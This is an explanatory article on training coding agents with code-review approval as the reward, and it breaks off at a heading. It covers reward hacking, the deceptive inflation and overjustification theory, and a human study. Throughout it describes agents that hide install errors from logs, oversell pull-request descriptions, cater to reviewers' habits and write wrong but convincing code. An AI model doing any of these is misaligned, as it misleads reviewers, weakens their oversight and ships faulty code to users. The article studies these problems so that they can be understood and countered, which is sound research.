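# Coding agents trained on review feedback: winning approval versus being correct

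## How a code review becomes a training signal

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software in response to requests in ordinary language. GitHub sells one as part of Copilot, and others include Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how its agent works. When someone assigns it a task, the agent explores the code in its own temporary environment, edits files, runs automated tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared codebase that other people can examine before it goes in. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. If a reviewer mentions the agent in a comment, it resumes work on the same change.

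Code reviewers leave a large record of the changes they accepted and rejected. A developer of coding agents could train on that record and reward the agent whenever reviewers approve its work. The agent would then earn more reward by writing better code, but also by making its code look better to reviewers. The question here is whether agents learn to do the latter, and in what forms. Nobody appears to have published a study that trains an agent on real pull-request reviews and then measures all of these forms. The evidence comes from similar cases, and judging how similar they are requires knowing how a review changes a model.

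### What a reviewer sees

The running example here is invented. A booking site lets hotels upload their reservations as a spreadsheet. The upload function reads dates in the American month-first order, so a French hotel's 25/12/2026 stops the upload with an error because there is no 25th month. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug. A correct fix would look up each hotel's date convention, which the site stores with the hotel's account, and read the date accordingly.

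The agent opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the page shows a written description with the discussion below it, the commits (saved steps of the work), the results of automated tests and other checks, and any findings from automatic scanners. It also shows the diff (the lines of code that the change adds, removes or alters). A status box lists whatever still blocks the merge, the act of accepting the change into the main version.

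The review page leaves out much of the evidence about whether the code works. Tests cover the inputs that somebody thought of, and the page doesn't show how the code behaves on others or what failures will appear in use. The agent's working steps, including things it tried and dropped, are in a separate session log. Since March 2026, each commit by GitHub's Copilot coding agent has linked to its log, as *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced, but reviewers still have to open it. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* adds that anyone with access to the repository can open the logs of cloud sessions by default, while sessions on a developer's own machine stay private unless the developer shares them.

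*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a change at Cal.com, a maker of scheduling software. The agent Devin rewrote a slow function and said in the description that its running time had fallen from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. It added a test that fails if the function takes longer than two seconds. Three minutes later a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved, and the first merged the change 1.1 hours after it had opened. Nobody reported running the measurement again, and even a one-second limit could not have confirmed 70 milliseconds.

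The claim may well have been true, but Qi and colleagues also re-ran 30 merged speed fixes by agents, and only 18 delivered the claimed speedup by the study's criterion. Three improved speed less than claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. The sample is small and covers only speed, which is harder to check by reading code than most other properties. It still shows that a merge does not prove that code is correct, and there is no indication that anyone had trained these agents on merges.

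### The marks a review leaves

According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer ends a review by approving the pull request, requesting changes, or commenting without doing either. The reviewer can also attach remarks to particular lines or suggest replacement code. Someone with permission then merges the change, and administrators can require approvals first. Someone may revert the change weeks later by making another change that undoes it, often because it turned out to be faulty.

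Approvals and merges come quickly and are already close to a yes or a no. Written comments carry more information, but somebody has to turn them into a score, and reviewers often leave none. In the 1,262 speed fixes that Qi and colleagues collected, 61% of rejections had no stated reason. A revert is the closest of these signals to a judgment of correctness, because by then people have used the code. But reverts come late, and projects also revert sound changes when their plans change. The outcome figures that GitHub lists for Copilot's administrators are the numbers of pull requests created and merged and the median time to merge, none of which covers what happens after the merge.

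A verdict also depends on more than the code. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, describe review as subjective and say it can be influenced by reviewers' experience and personal relationships. In Qi and colleagues' data, acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, but they detected no such difference in the kind of fix, its description or its tests.

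*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, reports that agents that fix issues in a codebase learn mainly from automated tests, with human preference in a supporting role. But tests leave out a lot that reviewers care about. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) points out that when two changes both pass, one may still add needless complexity or touch code outside the request, which affects how much rework it needs before anyone will merge it. Reviews contain that information, so developers have a good reason to train on them.

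### From a verdict to a change in the weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a situation *s* (here the request and the existing code), the weights determine the probability π(a | s, θ) of each output *a* the model could produce. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

The direct way is to use the human verdict as the reward. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the code editor Cursor does this for its autocomplete, which proposes the next edit while a programmer types. In a simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

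0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only when *p* exceeds one quarter. The weights then move along the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ].

J is the average reward, and R(s, a) is the reward for one output. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make that output more likely. Multiplying it by the reward sets the size and sign of the change, so training makes suggestions like the accepted ones more likely and suggestions like the rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only for outputs from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and repeat the process. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

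The same arithmetic applies when an agent is rewarded for merged pull requests instead of accepted suggestions. The expected reward rises with *p*, the probability of acceptance, whatever raises *p*. Cursor's autocomplete handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer who was about to write the code judges the suggestion. Pull requests, however, are far fewer, longer and slower to judge, and the reviewer is usually someone else, who relies partly on a description the agent wrote.

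That scarcity is one reason to bring in a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human verdicts. This is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the name for training that raises a model's score on a reward derived from human judgements. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the details of the loop, which in outline runs like this:

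1. Developers collect outputs together with people's verdicts on them.
2. They train the reward model to imitate the verdicts.
3. The agent attempts a large number of tasks, and the reward model scores each attempt.
4. The training algorithm moves the agent's weights by a formula of the kind above, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

For the date bug, the reward model would have learned from thousands of old pull requests and their outcomes, and it would score the agent's fix without anyone opening it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues built a training loop with reward models for code review, though theirs trains a model to write review comments rather than the code under review.

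Merged pull requests can also train a model without a reward. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub, removed unmerged ones, changes by bots and other noise, and trained a model to reproduce about two million of the rest. The model learns to write changes like the ones people accepted, but it learns nothing from the ones they rejected.

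### Three quantities to keep apart

Everything that follows depends on not confusing three things. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give each a symbol:

- Actual correctness (R\*): whether the code does what it should, on every input that matters.
- The reviewer's judgement (R_human): whether a person with limited time believes that it does.
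- The proxy reward (R_train): the score that the training algorithm actually uses.

In the programming experiment, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of about 34 per problem. A student had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct. The proxy reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

The proxy reward can differ from a person's judgement even without a reward model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training an autocomplete model the way Cursor does, records a rejection when the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the user had only stopped to answer the phone. The judgement itself is wrong whenever a reviewer misses a fault or objects to sound code.

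Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a less accurate guide once it becomes the target. In training, this takes the form of reward hacking, where the proxy reward goes up without the achievement it stands for. Some reward hacking is easy to spot, such as the summarising model Wen and colleagues mention, which scored well on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries. Reward hacking is worrying when the reviewer also rates the output more highly though it is no more correct, because the reviewer then approves work they ought to reject.

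### Three behaviours that could raise the reward

Suppose the agent has trained on approvals and is working on the hotel's spreadsheet. It writes a fix that guesses the date format. If the first number is greater than 12, the function treats it as the day. Otherwise, it still reads the date as American, with the month first.

The French hotel's 25/12/2026 now works, and so does 12/25/2026, so a reviewer who tries the date from the bug report and one American date will see two right answers. But 03/04/2026, which in France means 3 April, goes into the calendar as 4 March, with no error message. The same happens on the 132 days of the year whose day and month are different numbers no greater than 12. Before the fix, the upload stopped at 25 December and somebody noticed. This is *wrong code that looks right*, meaning that it fails on inputs that matter but that a reviewer is unlikely to try.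 Wen and colleagues saw something similar in their experiment, where wrong programs from the trained model passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators had written themselves.

The agent writes in its description that the change "adds full support for international date formats" and is thoroughly tested. The diff contains a guess about how to read ambiguous dates, and two test dates. A *persuasive description* leads the reviewer to rate a change higher than its diff deserves. It can do this without any false statements, for example by leaving out the ambiguous dates. An honest description would have mentioned them, and the reviewer would probably have asked for changes.

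The agent can also cater to a reviewer's habits. The maintainer of this part of the code asks in almost every review for a check against empty input and for more comments, so the agent adds a check for empty dates, which the spreadsheet reader has already filtered out, and a comment above each line. These additions satisfy a known concern in advance and make the review go more smoothly, but they don't make the function read dates any better. This behaviour is the hardest of the three to condemn, because human programmers do it all the time and a maintainer who keeps asking for a check may have good reasons. GitHub even supports it through custom instructions, which let a project's owners tell Copilot what they want. The behaviour becomes a fault when the addition does nothing for the code or draws attention away from a part that needed a closer look.

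### What else could look the same

Gaming the automated tests is a different problem, because tests are programs that developers can protect. For example, an agent might edit the tests. *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes a defence in which the scoring system starts from a fresh copy of the code, applies the agent's change and restores the protected test files before running the tests.

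The reward in *Li²SAO* is 1 only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. Protected test files are reset, so the agent gains nothing by editing them. Code review has no equivalent safeguard against an agent influencing what the reviewer pays attention to.

Plain error is harder to distinguish from the effects of training on approval. Many competent programmers would write the guessing fix when busy, so a single pull request can't show whether such training contributed to it. That requires comparing the same model before and after the training. Lack of skill should produce faults both where reviewers check and where they don't. If the faults that remain after training are concentrated where reviewers don't look, or if approval rises while correctness stays flat, the reward is the more likely cause.

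The same comparison is needed for polish. A model trained on two million merged pull requests, as Zhu and colleagues' model was, may write tidy, confident descriptions even if it has never been rewarded for approval, because people whose changes got merged tended to write that way. An assured tone in an agent's pull request is therefore weak evidence of anything, unless the tone grew stronger after training with that reward began.

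None of the three behaviours requires an intention to deceive. The gradient formula contains outputs, probabilities and rewards, but no term for motive, so if descriptions that oversell get more approvals, training makes the model more likely to write them. Wen and colleagues call the misleading of evaluators through ordinary training "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" because the developers did not set out to train a model that misleads. An agent might also plan to get a bad fix past a reviewer. The same definitions cover that agent and one with no such plan whose wrong fixes have become the kind that reviewers approve.

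## Why rewarding what reviewers see can favour appearance

Rewarding reviewers' approval can favour changes that only look correct, because reviewers can't see and understand everything a change does and have to guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an agent when the people judging it see only part of what happened. The evidence consists of proofs and small simulations about installing software, with no language model or pull requests, so it can explain why approval might reward appearance but not how often it does.

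### How a reviewer's belief becomes the reward

Let *h* stand for everything that happened while the agent worked, including what its code does. Let O(h) be the part the evaluator sees. For the hotel's date fix, *h* includes how the new function reads every possible date, while O(h) is the description, the diff and two passing tests. Let G(h) be the return, the true value of what happened by the evaluator's own standards.

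The evaluator can't read G(h) off the evidence. Lang and colleagues therefore assume that the evaluator forms a belief B(h′ | O(h)), which gives a probability to each history *h′* that might lie behind what they see. The evaluator then rates the work at its average value under that belief:

G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) · G(h′), summed over all histories h′.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the date function reads every date correctly, worth 10, and a 20% chance that it misreads some, worth −5. The rating is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, whether or not the function actually misreads dates, because both cases look the same on the review page.

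Averaging over everything an agent does gives two scores for its policy π, the rule by which it chooses what to do:

J(π) = E[G(h)] and J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(h)].

J measures how good the agent's work is, and J_obs measures how good it looks. In the setting Lang and colleagues study, evaluators compare two pieces of work at a time. They usually pick the one they rate higher, and do so more reliably when the ratings are further apart. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluators had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs instead of G (up to a constant that doesn't affect training) and so selects the agent with the highest J_obs.

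The same thing happens under direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. An approval is a cruder signal than a comparison, but the agent's work can still affect it only through what the reviewer sees. Two changes that look identical to the reviewer have the same chance of approval, even if one later puts guests in the calendar on the wrong day.

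### Overrating, underrating and a theorem

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into two errors:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(h) = max(0, G_obs(h) − G(h)). This is how far the rating exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't.
- Underestimation error: E⁻(h) = max(0, G(h) − G_obs(h)). This is how far the rating falls short of the true value, or zero if it doesn't.

If the date function misreads some dates, the reviewer's 7 overrates it by 12. If it reads them all correctly, the 7 underrates it by 3. Writing Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the average errors over an agent's work, it follows for every agent that

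Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which builds on this model, calls the right-hand side the evaluation error, meaning the amount by which the agent looks better than it is.

The two harmful behaviours are defined by comparison with a reference agent, here the one whose work is truly best. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overrate it more than they overrate the reference agent and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if evaluators underrate it less than they underrate the reference agent but its work is worse. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the full hour on last week's work instead, the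 supervisor is better informed but the student is worse off.

Their Theorem 4.5 has two conditions. The first is that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. The second is that the agent RLHF prefers is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal agent is not among those RLHF prefers. When both hold, the preferred agent shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly optimal agent.

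The preferred agent looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so its J_obs − J must be larger. By the equation above, its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. Since the agent looks better, a higher Ē⁺ is deceptive inflation. Since it is worse, a lower Ē⁻ is overjustification.

The theorem does not establish how often the conflict arises or how much damage it does. It also describes the end point of training with unlimited data, which no real training run reaches. Overrating alone does not show that something went wrong. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, evaluators overrate the best available choice because it looks the same as a better outcome that is too unreliable to aim for.

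### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues show both behaviours in agents that work in a terminal, where the evaluator reads only the log. In the first case, the agent's task is to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. It can stop after the drivers, try to install CUDA normally, or try with an addition to the command that discards error messages, so that the log shows a success but not a failure. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt is worth −5 if the errors are visible and −6 if they are hidden.

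Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. A normal attempt is then worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 on average, and an attempt that hides errors is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3, so the normal attempt is best. But an evaluator who finds nothing about CUDA in the log has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation, for a total of 1, or failed and hid the failure, for a total of −5. If the two seem equally likely, the evaluator rates the log at −2, which is higher than the −4 for a reported failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5, against 3.5 for the normal attempt, so RLHF selects the agent that hides them.

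This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. The agent gains by hiding failures until the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals one. When Lang and colleagues trained a small simulated agent on the choices of a simulated evaluator, its behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the arithmetic, but the agent had only seven possible states and was far simpler than one that writes software.

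Rewarding what reviewers see can also favour overselling a fix. An agent that guesses how to read dates such as 03/04/2026 earns more reward by leaving the guess out of its description, as long as reviewers rate that description above one that admits the guess. The fix also hides the problem in the code itself, because it replaces a visible error with silent ones.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent's best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a value of 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure rates the log of an agent that stopped at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An attempt with errors left visible scores 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, so RLHF favours an agent that tries the installation anyway to show that it is hiding nothing. With a more trusting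 evaluator, RLHF favours an agent that tries and hides the failures. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF favour the agent that stops, because a hidden attempt looks exactly like stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds.

The second case is about too much information. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same in the log as no attempt. A verbose setting prints a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Compared with stopping after Python, success is worth 5 with the default log and 4 with the verbose one, and failure is worth −1. If the installation succeeds half the time, trying it is worth 2 on average with the default log and 1.5 with the verbose one.

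An evaluator who thinks silence has only a 10% chance of meaning success estimates the value of the verbose attempt at 1.5, stopping after Python at 0.5 and the quiet attempt at −0.25. RLHF therefore selects the verbose agent, which gives up half a point of real value to prove that it did the work, a behaviour called overjustification. If the evaluator thinks silence has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, RLHF instead selects an agent that never installs NumPy but gets credit for installing it.

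The verbose log corresponds to additions made to satisfy a reviewer in advance, such as the needless check for empty dates. The agent makes them because a sound change might be rejected without them, but someone then has to read and maintain them. They count as overjustification only if they leave the work worse overall. If the same additions help a wrong change pass by distracting the reviewer, they are deceptive inflation.

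The problem is probably worse for pull requests than in these examples, because the agent writes the description of its own pull request and so has more control over what the reviewer sees. Lang and colleagues use log messages that come from the software being installed, and they set aside the case in which an agent itself tells people how its work turned out.

### How approval can rise as correctness falls

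An invented example shows how large the effect could be when the reward is approval. Let *c* be the share of an agent's changes that are correct, *a* the share of correct changes that reviewers approve, and *b* the false approval rate, the share of wrong changes that they approve. Overall approval is then

A = c·a + (1 − c)·b.

At the start, 60% of the agent's changes are correct, and reviewers approve 85% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 67%. Training could then lead the agent to write better code for the same reviewers, or to write slightly worse code and present it more persuasively.

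| Agent (all figures invented) | Correct | Correct changes approved | Wrong changes approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| Better code | 65% | 85% | 40% | 69.25% |
| More persuasive | 55% | 90% | 65% | 78.75% |

Training on approval rewards the last agent more, because its approval rises by 11.75 points, compared with 2.25 for the better coder. To reach the same approval by writing better code alone, an agent would have to raise its share of correct changes from 60% to about 86%. The last agent also gets more wrong changes approved, about 29 in every 100 pull requests, up from 16.

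The persuasive agent shows both of Lang and colleagues' behaviours, because it wins more approval than the better coder but is correct less often, and reviewers overestimate its work more and underestimate it less. If a correct change is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the approval rate is the reviewers' average rating, average overestimation rises from 0.14 for the better coder to about 0.29 for the persuasive agent, and average underestimation falls from about 0.10 to about 0.06.

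Persuasion also reduces the incentive to be correct. For the starting agent, correcting a wrong change raises its chance of approval by 45 percentage points, from 40% to 85%. For the persuasive agent, the gain is 25 points. If its approval rates for correct and wrong changes stayed the same, the persuasive agent could be correct 17% of the time and still be approved as often as the better coder.

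These results depend on the figures used, especially how far the agent can raise the false approval rate. If reviewers approved fewer than about 44% of the persuasive agent's wrong changes, training would favour the better coder. Wen and colleagues tested with human evaluators whether real training raises that rate by much.

### Reviewers who learn, and reviewers who run the code

The evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model never learns. It reads a silent log the same way no matter how many failures such logs have hidden, whereas a real maintainer would start to notice. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about probabilities. J_obs then equals J, because the overratings and underratings cancel out. In the invented example, a reviewer who knew that 55% of the persuasive agent's changes were correct would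 rate them at 55% on average, however well the descriptions read. Such an evaluator could even score the agent without looking at its work. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) makes somewhat weaker assumptions. It studies an AI assistant that shares the human's goals but may still withhold information. If the human knows the assistant's starting policy and the rule by which it changes, the human's beliefs stay calibrated, meaning that things believed 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. A calibrated prior belief over possible policies is also enough. The withheld information then leaves the human less certain but not systematically wrong.

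Few maintainers know how an agent's policy changes in training, and they adjust to those changes late. A reviewer judges a pull request with a belief about the agent they already hold, so a description that reads better than they expect still earns a higher rating. They become more sceptical only after seeing the results. A reward model trained on old reviews doesn't adjust, because it keeps predicting what reviewers thought when they wrote them. Collecting new feedback after each update, as Cursor does for its autocomplete, shortens the delay.

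Reviewers can also give worse feedback when they are wrong about what an agent can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in a human study that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred, and that simple priming could shift those beliefs. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but a car that learns from this preference and still drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In their simulations, evaluators who assumed the agent would be flawless often trained a worse one.

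A maintainer holds these beliefs about what the agent will do next as well as the kind Lang and colleagues describe, about what it has already done. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance rose with an agent's track record in a repository, which suggests that maintainers do update their beliefs. But a track record of merges is partly a record of past approvals, so an agent that had won them by overselling its work would gain trust in the same way.

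A reviewer can also run the code. This adds to what they see, and if they saw everything that mattered, G_obs would equal G, but they would still have to think of trying 03/04/2026. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show that the problem can survive even when nothing is hidden. They replace the belief over whole histories with a belief about features, such as whether a piece of work is correct. The evaluator's rating becomes

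G_obs = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present) × (how much they value it).

Those beliefs can be wrong even if the evaluator has seen everything, because judging features such as whether a mathematical proof is correct takes skill. Judging a diff also takes skill, even though it contains every changed line. Lang and Forré also recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand for staying in front of the ball, because this looked like grasping from the camera's angle.

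Running code also takes time, so reviewers only do it sometimes. Game theorists study such choices as inspection games, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies them to an AI that solves tasks and an auditor who can spend resources to check its work. In a simple version, a careless fix saves the agent effort worth *g* but brings a penalty *P* if the reviewer runs the code. The agent is indifferent between care and carelessness when the reviewer checks with probability g/P. If checking takes time worth *k* to the reviewer and catching a careless fix saves them a loss *L*, the reviewer is indifferent between checking and not checking when the share of careless fixes is k/L. In equilibrium both are indifferent, so doubling the penalty halves how often the reviewer checks but doesn't change the share of careless fixes. Making checking quicker does lower that share.

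A trained agent doesn't calculate like this player, but reviewers who grow to trust it may well behave like this auditor. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) includes the cost of checking in a model of firms that use AI agents, with hidden software tests as the example. It assumes that the agent's incentive to pursue the proxy score is proportional to e^(−s), where *s* is the amount of checking. One unit of checking would cut the incentive to 37% of its original size and two units to 14%, but no amount would remove it entirely. In this model, checking reduces the agents' wasted effort but also uses up money, so firms don't necessarily buy too little of it.

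Developers could instead correct for what evaluators believe. If they knew that the evaluators thought the robot had grasped the ball, they could credit the praise to grasping. Lang and colleagues tried this on their terminal examples, with the simulated evaluator's beliefs fully known. Training found the truly best agent in three of the four settings where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same with or without error hiding, so no one could work out the separate value of each from the evaluator's choices. Nobody has an exact model of a real maintainer's beliefs, so Lang and Forré look for ways to use approximate ones.

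Reviewers could also ask the agent what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct. They describe an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check what it says about temperature, which the reports include, but not about sunshine, which the reports leave out. An AI that states its own best guess and an AI that states whatever the developers would judge to be true can give identical answers throughout training, and may differ only on questions like the one about sunshine. The result rules out only a guarantee, so training may still produce an honest agent. But even if reviewers caught every false claim they could check, their feedback would not determine what the agent says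 about the dates that nobody tried.

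## Training experiments in which approval rose and correctness did not

In the invented example, the persuasive agent gains because reviewers approve more of its wrong changes. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with a real model and real people. They trained a code model on a reward that imitates a quick check, and programmers judged programs it wrote before and after the training. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. The experiment did not use pull requests or human preferences, and other researchers have since found faults in its code.

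### A reward that imitates a quick check

The tasks came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. The model reads a puzzle's description and has to write a complete Python program that solves it. Wen and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open code model with about seven billion weights, and trained it to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 puzzles. They then trained it on 2,165 puzzles with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method.

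Wen and colleagues lacked the large set of human verdicts on programs needed to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how programmers judge code. Participants often relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided difficult inputs such as large numbers or long strings. They based their proxy reward on this habit, using the two simplest tests, defined as the two passed by the most programs from the starting model.

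In the main study, the proxy reward closely imitated students' verdicts. Its correlation with a student's verdict was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two always move together. Two students' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63. A student's verdict and actual correctness correlated at only 0.49, so two easy tests predicted a student's verdict better than the program's correctness did.

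Most of the evaluators were students of computer science or electronic engineering, and all had experience with Python. Wen and colleagues hired 20 and kept 10 after a trial round, dropping those who submitted text that read like ChatGPT's or tested programs with input in the wrong format. For each puzzle, an evaluator saw one program and could run it on their own inputs within the ten-minute limit. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had written the program, and none judged the same puzzle twice.

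Evaluators rated their confidence that the program was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $9 for a right verdict with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. Someone with an even chance of being right would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities. A maintainer with doubts about a pull request can ask its author a question, which the student evaluators could not do.

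### Where the extra approval came from

The students' error rate, the share of all verdicts that were wrong, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Their false approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated that rate only on puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase is not explained by a change in which puzzles the model could solve.

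These figures also show which kind of mistake became more common. Let F be the share of all programs that are wrong but approved, and M the share that are correct but rejected. The error rate is F + M. As in Lang and colleagues' equation, approval exceeds correctness by the overrating minus the underrating, which here is F − M. The error rate rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, then

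change in F = (14.4 + 14.3) / 2 = 14.35 points, and change in M = (14.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 0.05 points.

Each one-point improvement in correctness would lower the first figure by half a point and raise the second by half a point. Because correctness barely rose, almost all of the students' additional mistakes favoured the model. Out of every 100 programs, about 14 more were both wrong and approved.

The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the starting model's, out of a possible 600, and they wrote slightly more tests, which also varied more. They made most of the additional mistaken approvals with 75% confidence rather than 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students knew the puzzles were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

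Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time if each person were equally likely to get better or worse. A statistical test that also accounted for the size of the changes gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect on these students was probably real, but the experiment is too small to show how large it would be among other programmers.

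### How the wrong programs got past the students

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. One of the trained model's wrong programs gave the right answer on all four tests a student ran, and the student declared it certainly correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set of tests. The starting model's program for that puzzle passed none of them, so training had made the program somewhat better as well as much more convincing.

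In another case, the trained model's program was much worse. Wen and colleagues print both programs along with the puzzle, which concerns a list of numbers that are each 1 or −1. A query gives a first and a last position in the list. The program must answer 1 if the whole list can be rearranged so that the numbers from the first position through the last add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. The program can find the answer by counting, because such a rearrangement exists exactly when the stretch has an even length and the list contains enough 1s to fill half of it and enough −1s to fill the other half.

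The starting model's program sorts the list and passes each query to a short function called `check`, which returns 1 if the numbers at the two ends of the queried stretch cancel out. The function clearly ignores everything in between, and the evaluators found the mistake easily.

The trained model's program has no such function. It sorts the queries by their last position and keeps a running total as it moves through the list. For each query, it subtracts one number from the total and answers 1 if the result is zero. Programmers use running totals to answer many queries quickly, so the approach looks professional, but the arithmetic here is unrelated to the question. The program does not account for rearranging the list. It answers 0 to every query that reaches the end of the list, and it updates a counter that it never uses.

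Three invented tests show how such a program can look better than the other. The answers come from tracing the two printed programs by hand.

| List | Positions in the query | Right answer | Starting model's program | Trained model's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who tried only the two longer lists would reject the starting model's program and approve the trained model's, which gets the last answer right by coincidence. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The trained model's program still passed every test its evaluator wrote, although a list of two numbers would have shown that it was wrong.

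The pattern went beyond this puzzle. Among wrong programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complex control flow (more branches and loops). Students who couldn't follow a program's logic had to rely on their tests, which the trained model's programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues call this obfuscation, but the reward can't have favoured unreadable code for its effect on readers, because it was based on running each program on two tests, regardless of readability. The tangled style was probably a side effect, perhaps of adding special cases until the simple tests passed. A reward based on reviewers' verdicts, however, could favour code because reviewers found it hard to fault.

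The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. In one puzzle, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a queue their change. The starting model's program reads the entries one and two places back in the queue without checking that they exist, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model's program checks before it reads two places back. Its logic is still wrong, but it passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

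This is similar to an agent that adds the checks a maintainer always asks for. However, the model had no information about the students' reading habits, and avoiding crashes was worth learning if only because a program that crashes on a simple test earns no reward.

### When the reward was correctness

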